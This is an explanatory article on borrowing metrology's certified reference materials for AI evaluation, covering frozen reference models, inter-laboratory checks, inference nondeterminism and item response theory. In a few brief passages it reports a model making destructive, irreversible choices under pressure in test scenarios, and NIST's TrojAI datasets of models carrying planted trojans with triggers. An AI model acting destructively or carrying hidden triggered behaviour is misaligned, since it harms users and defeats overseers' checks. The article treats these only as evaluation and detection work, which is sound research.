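# Frozen Reference Models and Held-Out Test Sets as Reference Standards for AI Evaluation

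## What is a certified reference material, and what would match it in AI evaluation?

A certified reference material is a stable, uniform sample that comes with a certificate. The certificate gives the value of some property of the sample, the uncertainty of that value, and the chain of comparisons that connects it to an accepted standard. Laboratories measure these samples to check whether their instruments and methods give correct results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sells more than 1,300 kinds, including frozen blood plasma, notched steel bars and infant formula. AI evaluation has no established counterpart. Whether it could have one depends first on which part of an AI test corresponds to the sample.

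Suppose a town's laboratory tests the drinking water and finds almost no lead. As the NIST researcher John Molloy points out, either the water is clean or the equipment has failed, and the reading looks the same in both cases. The laboratory can find out which is true by testing a sample with a known lead content.

Beauchamp, Camara and colleagues (2020), in *Metrological Tools for the Reference Materials and Reference Instruments*, work through an idealised case with numbers. A chemist wants to measure a vitamin D metabolite in human serum. The instrument does not display a concentration. It produces a peak on a chart, and the chemist has to convert the area of the peak into a concentration. So the chemist first dilutes a certified solution of the compound to several known strengths, measures each one, and fits a straight line:

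Y = α + βX

Here X is the concentration in nanograms per gram, Y is the peak area, and the fit gives α = 0.04 and β = 10.00. Next the chemist takes a vial of frozen serum with a certified content of 3.06 ± 0.11 ng/g and treats it as an unknown. The peak area is 30.6. Solving for X gives (30.6 − 0.04) / 10.00, or 3.06 ng/g, with an uncertainty of ±0.24. That is wider than the certificate's ±0.11 because the peak reading and the fitted line both add uncertainty.

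The agreement in this example is perfect, but it doesn't have to be. If the two uncertainties are independent, they combine as √(0.24² + 0.11²) ≈ 0.26, so a result of 2.85 would still agree with the certificate, but a result of 2.5 would not. *Matrix Certified Reference Materials* (2025), a review, stresses that a sound result can fall outside the certified interval because the interval covers only uncertainty about the material, not uncertainty about the laboratory's method.

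### The definition

ISO 17034, the international standard for producers of reference materials, defines a *reference material* as one that is uniform and stable enough, in one or more specified properties, for its intended use in measurement. It becomes a *certified* reference material when the producer determines the property by a metrologically valid procedure (metrology is the science of measurement) and issues a certificate with the value, its uncertainty and a statement of traceability.

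A plain reference material may have no accepted value, as Carson (2023) notes in an article for the standards body ASTM. Under JCGM's *reference material* entry in the official vocabulary of metrology, a material without an assigned value can still be used to check precision, which is how closely repeated measurements agree. Calibration requires an assigned value, and so does checking trueness, which is how close the average of many measurements comes to the right answer.

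Whether a material is uniform enough depends on how it is used. Beauchamp and colleagues give the example of a sediment certified for chromium. It may work well for methods that use 500 milligrams at a time but fail for methods that use 5 milligrams, because one chromium-rich grain can distort the result in a sample that small.

The property doesn't have to be a quantity either. NIST certifies that a batch of plant material is *Ginkgo biloba*, which is a nominal property, meaning a name or category with no size. Ordinal properties fall between nominal properties and quantities. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by hardness but doesn't show how much harder one mineral is than the next. Much of what AI researchers have built so far is nominal or ordinal.

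### From raw material to certificate

The producer first decides who needs the material and for what, then prepares it. For its drinking-water standard, NIST starts with very pure water and adds the regulated elements one at a time, in an order that keeps them from reacting and forming clumps. For its plasma standard, it pooled 20 litres of blood plasma from 100 donors and packed it in one-millilitre units. Because NIST added the elements to the water itself, it knows roughly what the water contains, but it has to measure the plasma to find out what is in it.

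The producer then tests whether the units are uniform, because each customer receives only one or a few of them. Typically it draws 10 to 30 units at random, takes two or three portions from each, and measures the portions in random order. If results differ more between units than within a unit, the units themselves differ, and the producer must reject the batch or widen the stated uncertainty.

The producer then tests whether the material stays stable in storage and transport. It can keep units at the planned temperature and measure some of them at intervals, or heat units and use their faster decay to predict the decay at the planned temperature. An instrument that drifts over the years can make a stable material appear to decay. To avoid this, the producer can move units at intervals to a temperature at which the material does not change, then measure them all in a single session. Checks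 continue after the material is sold. NIST measured its oyster-tissue standard for 19 years as a control in other work, and five results, four for aluminium and one for cobalt, disagreed with the certificate. Beauchamp and colleagues attributed the discrepancies to the measurements rather than to changes in the material, because the five results followed no trend over time and results for chemically similar elements did not shift with them.

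Then the producer assigns the value. NIST may use a single method of the highest rank, two or more independent methods, or one of its own methods together with results from outside laboratories. The methods should be independent because two that share a flaw will give the same wrong answer. Full independence is rare, so chemists usually vary only the steps most likely to go wrong. Outside laboratories may contribute measurements, but Carson explains that ISO 17034 does not allow the producer to outsource assigning or approving the value.

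The uncertainty budget gathers up what the earlier steps found. In the usual form, the standard uncertainties add as squares:

u² = u²(value assignment) + u²(differences between units) + u²(storage) + u²(transport)

For a sample that a laboratory will open more than once, Carson adds a term for repeated use. The producer then multiplies the standard uncertainty u by a coverage factor k to get the expanded uncertainty, U = k·u. With k = 2, the interval has about a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value, and the serum's ±0.11 corresponds to a standard uncertainty of about 0.055.

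The last element is the certificate, which must state the value and its uncertainty and establish *traceability*, an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations linking the result to an accepted standard. Each link adds some uncertainty. In the vitamin D case, the chain runs from the chemist's result to the certified solution, then to a highly pure primary standard, and then to the International System of Units (SI). Some chains end at a prescribed procedure instead. The value for dietary fibre, for example, depends on the procedure used, and a different procedure would measure a different thing. The certificate must identify the procedure for such *method-dependent* values, whereas any valid method that works properly should give the same number for other values.

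The certificate also carries an expiry date, unless the producer has grounds to expect the material to remain stable indefinitely, as with most alloys. NIST normally stops selling a material three months before that date, and extends the date if new measurements justify it. If a value comes into doubt earlier, NIST stops sales until new measurements resolve the question. NIST allows one or two years to develop a material and up to three more to measure and document it.

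### Calibration, validation and quality control

Laboratories use these materials in three main ways. They *calibrate* an instrument by establishing how its readings relate to the quantity of interest, as the chemist did with the diluted solutions. They *validate* a method by gathering evidence that the whole method gives acceptable results on realistic samples, which was the purpose of the frozen serum. For routine *quality control*, they measure the same material week after week, plot the results on a chart, and investigate when the results drift. Most laboratories do quality control with cheaper materials of their own, which they have compared with a certified one, because NIST cannot supply enough for the world's daily needs.

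The same material cannot be used both to calibrate a procedure and to validate it. If the chemist had fitted the line to the frozen serum and then measured the serum again, agreement would have shown only that the instrument was steady and the arithmetic correct. Someone makes the same mistake if they adjust an AI test until a certain model gets its expected score, then present that score as evidence that the test works.

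Validation also requires a material that behaves in the instrument as real samples do, a property called commutability.

### The parts of an AI test

A *benchmark* is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each question or task is an *item*. The *harness* is everything else used to run the test: the software, the prompts, any tools the model may use, and the limits on its answers. The *score* is the resulting number, often the share of items answered correctly.

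In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) gave an open language model 50 items from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, and it answered 42 correctly, a score of 84 per cent. The uncertainty of that score depends on what it is meant to measure. In a study of 22 language models, NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the items in the test, from generalised accuracy, which concerns all the items of that kind that the test might have contained. For generalised accuracy, the textbook formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard uncertainty of about 5 percentage points, and so a 95 per cent interval of roughly ±10 points. For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty is whether the model would answer the same 50 items the same way again. A certificate for a model's score would have to specify which kind of accuracy was measured.

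The harness can matter more than either. Northen and Wang ran another test under a tight limit on answer length. For models that reason at length before answering, the harness could score only about 5 or 6 per cent of the responses. When they required the answer in a structured format, the share rose to between 96 and 100 per cent for the same models. A score is therefore a method-dependent value, like the figure for dietary fibre, and means little without the procedure used to obtain it.

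With the vocabulary in place, the correspondence runs as follows.

| In the laboratory | In AI evaluation | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument and written procedure | Benchmark and harness | A new prompt or answer limit amounts to a new instrument |
| Unknown sample | Model under test | Developers can train a model for the test |
| Certified reference material | Frozen model with a known score | The score holds for one harness only |
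| Uniformity between units | Identical copies of the model's files | Hardware and software can still alter the answers |
| Protected instrument | Held-out test set | Each use may reveal something about the items |
| Calibration curve | Fixed scale from item response theory | The unit of ability is a convention |
| Traceability to the SI | Documented links from a score to a reference | The chain has no accepted end point |

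The third row matters most. In a laboratory, the instrument measures the reference material in the same way as it measures an unknown sample. In an AI test, the model takes the place of the sample. An evaluator who keeps a *reference model*, an AI model preserved unchanged, can run it through a benchmark again later and compare the new score with the old one. If the score has changed by more than its uncertainty, something in the benchmark or the harness has changed.

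Preserving a reference model requires a more exact identifier than its public name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that companies keep the public name of a hosted model while they change its weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), its safety filters or the system that serves it. Conventional software has version numbers and cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if the file does, and a reference model needs the same. Even then, identical files do not guarantee identical behaviour. Northen and Wang ran one of their models with its weights stored as 4-bit numbers and again with 16-bit numbers. At the highest pressure level, it made a destructive choice in four of 22 scenarios (18.2 per cent) with the 4-bit weights and in one (4.5 per cent) with the 16-bit weights. Chance may account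 for some of the difference, but a certificate would still have to fix the number format.

A *held-out test set*, a set of items that evaluators keep from model developers, is part of the measuring instrument because evaluators use it to measure models. It is easily mistaken for the reference material because both are fixed and carefully guarded. NIST's new Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation uses held-out data as part of the instrument. Volunteers submit models, and NIST runs them on blind data inside a closed testbed to lower the risk that the models have been trained on the test data.

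Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that predict success on an item from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties, such as its difficulty. An IRT model converts a pattern of right and wrong answers into a position on a scale of ability, just as the chemist's fitted line converts a peak area into a concentration.

Evaluators also use the word "reference" more loosely. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes reference-based metrics, which compare a system's output with a model answer, and baselines, which are existing systems used for comparison. A baseline plays a similar role to a reference material, but it usually lacks a guarantee that it will stay the same and a value with a stated uncertainty.

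### Benchmarks as instruments

AI research first drew on metrology mainly by comparing benchmarks to measuring instruments. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) began by observing that nobody reports a length or a mass without considering the device's precision, while AI researchers routinely compared two systems on a benchmark without asking whether it was precise enough to detect the difference between them. Their example was WS353, a list of 353 word pairs, each rated for similarity from 0 to 10 by 13 to 16 people. A system's score is the rank correlation between its similarity values and the average human ratings.

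They tested the precision, resolution and reproducibility of WS353. To measure precision, they calculated the spread of ratings for the same word pair, which had an average standard deviation of 1.7 points on the ten-point scale. To measure resolution, the smallest difference an instrument can detect, they asked new raters which of two pairs was more similar. WS353's ratings matched these direct judgements 95 per cent of the time only when the two pairs' ratings differed by at least 1.8 points. About 46 per cent of the differences between pairs are smaller than that. To test reproducibility, they collected the ratings again years later from other people, and the average for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19.

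Welty and colleagues then compared four published systems with scores between 0.739 and 0.841, and concluded that WS353 could not distinguish them. That conclusion goes a little too far, though their broader complaint that nobody had checked is still valid. They correlated each system with each rater separately and ran t-tests on the correlations, which gave p-values from 0.19 to 0.72. These values seem to come from an unpaired test, which treats each system as if a separate panel had judged it. Because the same raters were used for all four systems, a paired test would have removed much of the variation between raters. The order of the systems also stayed the same when Welty and colleagues scored them against the fresh ratings.

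The scores also fell so far under the fresh ratings that the worst system on the original WS353 scored higher than the best system on the second re-collection. The systems' predictions were stored data and had not changed, so the instrument, here the human ratings, must have changed. Without using the term, Welty and colleagues had done what a laboratory does with a reference material: they had measured a fixed sample on three instruments and found that the instruments disagreed. They instead likened the human ratings to the original metre rod, a "reference standard" against which to calibrate. That comparison makes sense where human judgement defines the quantity, as with word similarity, but it fits poorly where an item has a correct answer and people want to know how capable the model is.

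*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) calls this work "model metrology". It compares AI evaluation to astronomy and microbiology in the early seventeenth century, when scientists ground their own lenses, and calls for a separate profession of instrument makers. Their tests would be constrained to a concrete task, easy for outsiders to run, and dynamic, with new items generated for each test because a model can memorise a fixed dataset. One of the paper's examples is an airline chatbot that promised a customer a discount the airline did not offer. A test generated from the airline's own rules might have revealed this risk, which general benchmarks did not.

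I think ever-changing tests increase the need for fixed references. In laboratory practice, users seem to need an unchanging sample more when their instrument changes more often.

 

Later papers repeat the 2019 complaint. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found little metrology of any kind in AI evaluation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examines benchmarks on which one language model grades another's answers and researchers announce progress based on a score of 7.4 against 7.2. Part of the error in these scores comes from judges that happen to favour particular systems. This part has variance σ²/n, where σ² measures how much such favour varies and n is the number of judges. Adding test items does not reduce it, because the variance does not depend on the number of items.

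### Reference models in name and in practice

Metrology institutes have begun to apply the vocabulary of standards to AI. At a workshop reported by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, 2024), Agnès Delaborde of the French institute LNE spoke about certifying AI models, and Tobias Schäffter of the German institute PTB spoke about reference data. Certifying a model here probably means vouching for a product, which differs from issuing a sample with a known score. LNE slides on the BIPM website list "Missing reference values and methods" among the difficulties of applying metrology to AI. The British institute NPL argues that metrology institutes' experience with traceability could carry over to AI systems.

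Northen and Wang come closest to proposing a certified reference material for AI evaluation. They cite metrology's practice of calibrating instruments against "reference artifacts of certified value", and they have released three models to serve as such artifacts. They made all three by further training the same open model on texts that favour outcomes good for people, the living world and AI alike. The first model had a little of this training, the second had more and the third had the most. Anyone with a test meant to detect how much of this training a model has had can try it on the three models. Northen and Wang accept a test only if its ranking of the models has a correlation of at least 0.90 with the true order. With three models and no ties, only a perfect ranking meets that threshold.

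Their own standard test, which puts a model under mounting pressure to choose an irreversible harm, failed to rank the models correctly. It easily separated the original model from the three trained ones, but it got the order of the trained ones backwards, because the most heavily trained model gave way most often. Two other candidate tests reached correlations of 0.50 and 0.00. The standard test's failure shows the value of reference models, since nobody could have found the fault from the scores alone. These particular models are limited, though, because their known value is their rank by amount of training, and the behaviour a user would care about does not follow that rank.

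*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) also makes an explicit laboratory comparison but assigns the roles differently. It likens checking chatbots that judge scientific claims to calibrating a balance or a melting-point apparatus. The AI is the instrument, and the reference is a written case that either has been verified as correct or contains one documented error. The check is whether the chatbot casts doubt on a correct case or misses the error in a flawed one.

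The largest body of practice does not use the term "certified reference material". In the US government's TrojAI programme, researchers built detectors for trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model and that a trigger sets off. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) recounts that NIST produced "reference datasets" of whole AI models, some clean and some with trojans, and tested the detectors on models that the detectors' developers had not seen. *Cassandra* (2020), which describes one such detector, reports that the first two public sets held 200 and 1,000 image classifiers, half of them with trojans. The two halves were equally accurate on ordinary images, so accuracy could not reveal which models had trojans. In the terms of ISO 17034, these models are samples with a nominal property, much like the certified ginkgo. *Computational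 Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) proposes a similar resource for legal compliance, made up of complete snapshots of AI systems, with weights, data and documentation, that human experts have labelled as breaking or obeying particular rules.

In TrojAI and in Northen and Wang's set, the makers know the value because they set it themselves, as NIST's technicians do when they add lead to the water standard. Nobody knows how to add a measured amount of general capability to a model, so a reference model for capability would be more like the pooled plasma, whose producer could learn its contents only by measuring them repeatedly and by more than one method.

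## How can a frozen model be used to check an evaluation?

Before laboratories can measure a reference model, a *custodian*, the body that looks after the model, has to save its weights and the smaller files it needs to run. These files include the tokenizer, which splits text into the short pieces (tokens) that a language model reads and writes, and the chat template, which wraps each question in the markers used in training. The custodian publishes a cryptographic hash of every file so that anyone who receives a copy can check that it matches the original.

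The custodian then holds the harness constant. NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators record the model version, the provider that runs it, the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates, the scoring rules and the settings for generating text. One of those settings, the *temperature*, controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero, the software always chooses the most probable token.

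Small omissions from such a record can matter. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared the output of identical models on different chips and found that one Llama model's chat template inserts the current date into the prompt. When a series of tests ran past midnight, the new date changed the prompts. This accounted for differences of up to 37.6 per cent between chips that otherwise agreed, which had looked like a hardware fault.

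Next, several laboratories each run the frozen model through the fixed harness several times. The custodian combines their scores into an assigned value and calculates its uncertainty from the spread within and between laboratories. Any laboratory that joins later has to reproduce the assigned value before its results on other models count.

### A worked example

Suppose the certificate gives the reference model a score of 62.0 per cent on a fixed set of items, with a standard uncertainty of 0.8 percentage points. A new laboratory runs the model on the same items and gets 59.5 per cent, with a standard uncertainty of 0.6 points from its repeated runs. The two uncertainties are independent, so they combine as squares:

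√(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0

With a coverage factor of 2, the expanded uncertainty is 2.0 points. The scores differ by 2.5 points, so the laboratory fails the check and has to look for the cause.

Now suppose the laboratory had drawn 1,000 fresh items of the same kind. Its score would depend partly on which items it happened to draw. The textbook formula puts that sampling uncertainty at √(0.595 × 0.405 / 1,000), or about 1.55 points, and the total becomes:

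√(0.8² + 0.6² + 1.55²) ≈ 1.85

The expanded uncertainty is now 3.7 points, and the same gap of 2.5 passes.

The results differ because a set of items that happens to be hard is equally hard for every laboratory that uses it, so its difficulty cancels when the two scores are compared. With fresh items it doesn't cancel, and a lower score may only mean that the laboratory drew harder questions. Passing on fresh items is therefore weak evidence that the harness works. The laboratory would need about 4,300 fresh items for a gap of 2.5 points to fail the check. The calculation also assumes that 62.0 is the model's score on items of this kind in general. If it is only the score on the original items, the chance involved in selecting those items adds uncertainty and weakens the check further.

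With a coverage factor of 2, about one sound laboratory in twenty will fail by chance. A laboratory that fails can reasonably repeat the test if it averages all its runs. If it keeps only the run that falls within the limits, it can pass with a faulty harness. It can also pass by adjusting its prompts until the score is near 62.0. The custodian could prevent this by withholding the assigned value until the laboratory submits its score.

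Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, has used a similar check on developers' claims. It compared each developer's reported score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with its own baseline score and tested whether chance could explain the difference. Epoch's scores had standard errors of about 2 to 3 points, and the test did not account for uncertainty in the developers' scores.

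Epoch AI ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on the hardest part of GPQA and measured a score of 55 ± 3 per cent, compared with the reported 65 per cent. Epoch attributed the gap to settings but could not identify which ones, because benchmark administrators often do not report the prompt and temperature they used.

### Laboratories that tested the same model

The closest thing to a trial of the full procedure took place in October and November 2024, when the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (now NAAIMES) published the results in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

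On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Their scores still differed by more than 5 points. After sharing their code and transcripts, they traced the difference to how each harness extracted the final answer and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent.

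| Institute | GSM8K (per cent correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The institutes described the corrected GSM8K results as aligned, but the UK and US scores are still 1.6 points apart. Their stated uncertainties combine to an expanded uncertainty of just under 1.6 points, so the gap is right at the limit of what those uncertainties can explain. They also seem to be the wrong kind of uncertainty for this comparison. They match the textbook formula for the error from sampling GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, but that error largely cancels when two laboratories use the same questions. The gap, about 21 questions, may therefore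 reflect a real difference in method, possibly the worked examples, which the US and Singapore shared and the UK did not. NIST has warned that common ways of reporting benchmark results conflate different notions of performance, and this appears to be an example.

SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer. The institutes deliberately varied their prompts on this test, and their scores spread over 9.4 points even though none of them had made an error. If a certificate fixed the model and the questions but did not specify the prompt, it would have to state an uncertainty several points wide.

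The network's later exercises concentrated on methods and settings. The second, described in NAAIMES's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third covered *agents*, models that use software tools over many steps. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, labelled E and F, on 40 hacking tasks from Cybench and 79 from Intercode. All three started with the same temperature, tools and token limit, and with ten attempts at each task. Each then varied different settings while holding the others constant.

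The exercise gives a custodian some idea of how many times to repeat an agent test. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, so a single attempt at each would have given a noisy score. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Prompts had less effect than in the 2024 exercise. Model E's average on Intercode fell from 67.5 to 62.0 per cent with extra instructions to reason, but the prompt had no significant effect in a statistical model fitted to all the data.

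### What passing the check leaves open

A failed check can expose a wrong prompt, a missing tool, a scoring bug, answers cut off too early or a fault in how the model is run. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* divides such problems into those of benchmark setup and model access. They can arise without anyone making an obvious mistake. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a news report on that work, notes that one popular test library sets the temperature to 0, another to 0.5 and a third to 1.0. The same model scored from 74 to 80 per cent on GPQA Diamond depending on the configuration.

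Agreement between laboratories on the reference model's score cannot show that the test measures the right thing. Ten laboratories could all get 62.0 per cent on a set of "reasoning" questions that the model can answer from memory. The check also cannot detect leaked questions, because a frozen model has finished its training. Its score stays the same after a leak, while the scores of newer models may rise.

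A harness that works for the reference model can still be faulty for another model. Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse at high temperatures while Model F was hardly affected. They suspect that Model F's other settings, which ruled out unlikely tokens, protected it. If a laboratory had set the temperature too high by mistake and used Model F as its reference, the harness would probably have passed the check, and the laboratory would then have underrated Model E. In laboratory terms, Model F is not commutable with Model E for this fault, because the two models respond to it differently.

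The same problem arises when the model under test is much stronger than the reference. A token limit that is ample for the reference may stop a stronger model halfway through a long solution. Models also hit limits at different rates. On failed Cybench tasks, Model E hit the limit of 2.5 million tokens about 81 per cent of the time and Model F only 19 per cent. Doubling the limit barely changed Model E's success rate, so the limit wasn't the cause of the failures, but the institutes had to test the larger limit to find that out. NAAIMES therefore treats *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, as a series of experiments on each model, which a reference model cannot replace.

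Using several reference models, some strong and some weak, would cover more faults. Such a panel could also help to calibrate the items themselves.

### Whether a frozen model stays frozen

A model's files would pass a producer's tests for uniformity and stability, since all copies with the right hash are identical and do not decay, but the model's answers are less dependable.

A frozen model can produce different text from the same prompt because computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the order can also change on a single chip when a server processes more requests at once. Usually this doesn't affect the text. But when two candidate tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text may then differ.

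Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrates the effect with a large open model, Qwen3-235B. The researchers asked it about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on how many requests were in progress, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change increased the time for a batch of requests from 26 seconds to 42.

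A model's answers can change in wording without changing its score, so in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy directly. They ran four small open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of about 9 points across the 12 set-ups. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each answer changes accuracy by 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

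Repeated runs on one machine can therefore understate uncertainty. At temperature zero, a laboratory that repeats the test under identical conditions may get the same score each time and report an uncertainty of zero, while a laboratory with different chips may consistently get another score. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling at a higher temperature and averaging many runs. When they averaged four such runs on MATH500, the standard deviation between set-ups was 0.3 to 0.6 points at the usual 16-bit precision, close to the run-to-run figure in the worked example.

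The alternative is to remove the variation. Yuan and colleagues removed most of it by computing with 32-bit numbers. Cooper and colleagues went further and fixed the order of the additions in the model's largest calculations. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, between 31 and 100 per cent of problems produced different text on at least two of their three chip types. With the fixed order, the text matched on every problem in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, the text differed on one problem, but the final answer was the same. All three chips came from Nvidia, so it is not yet known whether the method works across manufacturers.

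Exact reproduction would make the check much more sensitive. A laboratory could compare its output with the custodian's word for word, and any mismatch would point to a fault in how it runs the model. Exact reproduction would not improve the assigned value, though. A model that produces the same output on 30 competition problems every time may get the same lucky score every time, so the assigned value should still come from an average over many runs.

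### Copies run by different companies

Differences between the companies that host open models cause bigger problems than rounding. Many laboratories cannot run a large model themselves, so they pay a provider to do it. Some providers compress the weights into lower-precision numbers (*quantization*) to save money, and others make mistakes in the template or the settings. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering the open model gpt-oss-120B. Their scores differed by up to 4.8 points on a combined measure of quality and up to 9.5 points on AIME 2025, or about three questions out of 30. Part of the AIME difference is probably due to chance.

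The software developer Simon Willison has pointed out that knowing a hosted model's precision is not enough to predict how it will perform. *DiFR* (2025) compared five public services for Llama 3.1 8B with a local copy, using 2,000 prompts at temperature zero. Three services diverged from the copy noticeably more than the other two. The paper cautions that this could come from heavy quantization or from harmless differences in the template or tokenizer.

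When a laboratory fails the reference-model check, either its harness or its copy of the model may be at fault, so it helps to test the copy separately. The method in *Forty Questions* (2026) puts 96 short questions to a hosted model four times each, then compares the pattern of one-word answers with stored profiles of 94 models and with the same model at other providers. It is cheap enough to run before every evaluation: an audit of 104 services, 96 of which could be scored, cost $7.20 in total. It can suggest that the provider is running the wrong model or an altered one, but it doesn't measure how much capability the model has lost.

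Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open Kimi models, has built something closer to a certificate, the K2 Vendor Verifier. The original version checked tool calls, the structured requests that a model writes to have a program run. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, it replays Moonshot's prompts through a provider's service and compares the tool calls with those from Moonshot's official service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer who ran the verifier on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and ended up recommending only copies of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates. This is a good reason to hash the template as well as the weights.

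With its K2.6 model, Moonshot extended the verifier to six checks, each chosen to expose particular faults. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the first check confirms that the provider enforces the right settings. Another uses AIME 2025 because long answers expose memory faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. Moonshot publishes reference scores from its own service, such as 98.4 per cent on AIME 2025 averaged over 32 runs, along with the temperature and token limit. Running all six checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot began the project after finding widespread differences between providers, many of them due to wrong settings.

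Kimi's reference scores have a fixed procedure and a named producer, but no stated uncertainty. They also come from a single laboratory, which sells access to the model in competition with the providers it checks. A second laboratory could supply much of what is missing by running the same weights on its own machines.

NAAIMES recommends a less formal version of the same check, in which evaluators compare early results with published scores and investigate any large discrepancy, in case the model they have reached is running in a degraded state. It suggests doing this on a small exploratory set of two to five items. With five items, the standard uncertainty for a model that scores 62 per cent is about 22 points, so evaluators could notice a broken service but not a mildly degraded one.

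### Graders, tools and websites

Many tests now use a second model to grade the answers, and that model needs to be frozen too. If a company updates the grader, the reference model's score can change even though the reference model has not. An evaluator can check for this by keeping the reference model's old answers and having the grader mark them again. If the marks shift by more than the grader's ordinary run-to-run variation, the grader has changed.

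A stable grader can still be wrong. In another part of the network's third exercise, Seah and colleagues compared two models' judgements of whether agents had behaved safely with those of human annotators, in nine languages. One judge disagreed with the humans in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but for Mandarin Chinese both were stricter. A reference check that used the same judge everywhere would not have revealed this, because every laboratory's results would have had the same bias. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to validate a grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

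An agent's task may also depend on a website, a downloadable file or a program that somebody later updates or removes. In the hacking tests, an automated scan of the Intercode transcripts found that agents had tried to open a missing, corrupted or wrongly formatted file in about half of the runs. It also flagged failed internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks. A custodian can freeze local copies of the files and websites along with the model, which makes the check more stable but less like ordinary use, where the web keeps changing. If the task needs the live web, a fall in the reference model's score may be the first sign that something online has changed.

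### Open or closed weights

Anyone can hold a copy of an open-weight model, so a laboratory can verify the hashes, choose the precision and run secret questions on its own machines. With a closed model, the laboratory sends its questions to the developer's service and has to trust that the model behind the name is still the same. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about a French government site for comparing chatbots, notes that the site's operators cannot tell whether a closed service returns the model's own answer or adds hidden processing, uses tools or switches to another model.

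Open weights lose much of this advantage when a laboratory uses them through a hosting service. *How far behind are open models* notes that evaluators with private questions may choose hosts that promise not to retain data, and that degraded service from those hosts could make open models look worse than they are. An open reference model therefore works best for laboratories with enough hardware to run it themselves.

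The best closed models are also stronger than the best open ones. An open reference model can check most of the harness, but if it fails nearly all of the hardest items, it cannot show that those items work properly. A closed model could check them only if its developer kept the exact version running, and developers do retire models that others still use as fixed references. A developer could instead deposit the weights with a custodian, which would run the model for other laboratories without releasing the files.

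## How does item response theory put models and questions on one scale?

A percentage score depends on the questions as much as on the model. If a model's score drops from 80 to 60 per cent when an evaluator changes the questions, the new questions may just be harder. Percentages also stop separating models near the top of the range. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus and Qwen Plus, which score 91.3 and 90.4 per cent on GPQA but differ by more than 20 per cent on a harder test of the same type. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates ability and difficulty separately, so examiners can compare people who sat different exams.

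### The Rasch model

The simplest version takes its name from Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b. The probability of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between θ and b. When they are equal, the test-taker has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73 per cent when ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88 per cent when it is two units above, and 27 per cent when it is one unit below. Plotted against ability, the probability forms an S-shaped curve called the logistic function. Statisticians write this function as σ, which shortens the formula to P = σ(θ − b). The unit is the *logit*, and each extra logit multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7.

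Suppose model X answers one item correctly in 73 per cent of attempts and a second item in 27 per cent. The first item must then be one logit below X's ability and the second one logit above it. If model Y gets the first item right 88 per cent of the time, Y is one logit more able than X, and the formula predicts that Y will get the second item right half the time, which an evaluator can test. With many models and items, a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded answers most probable.

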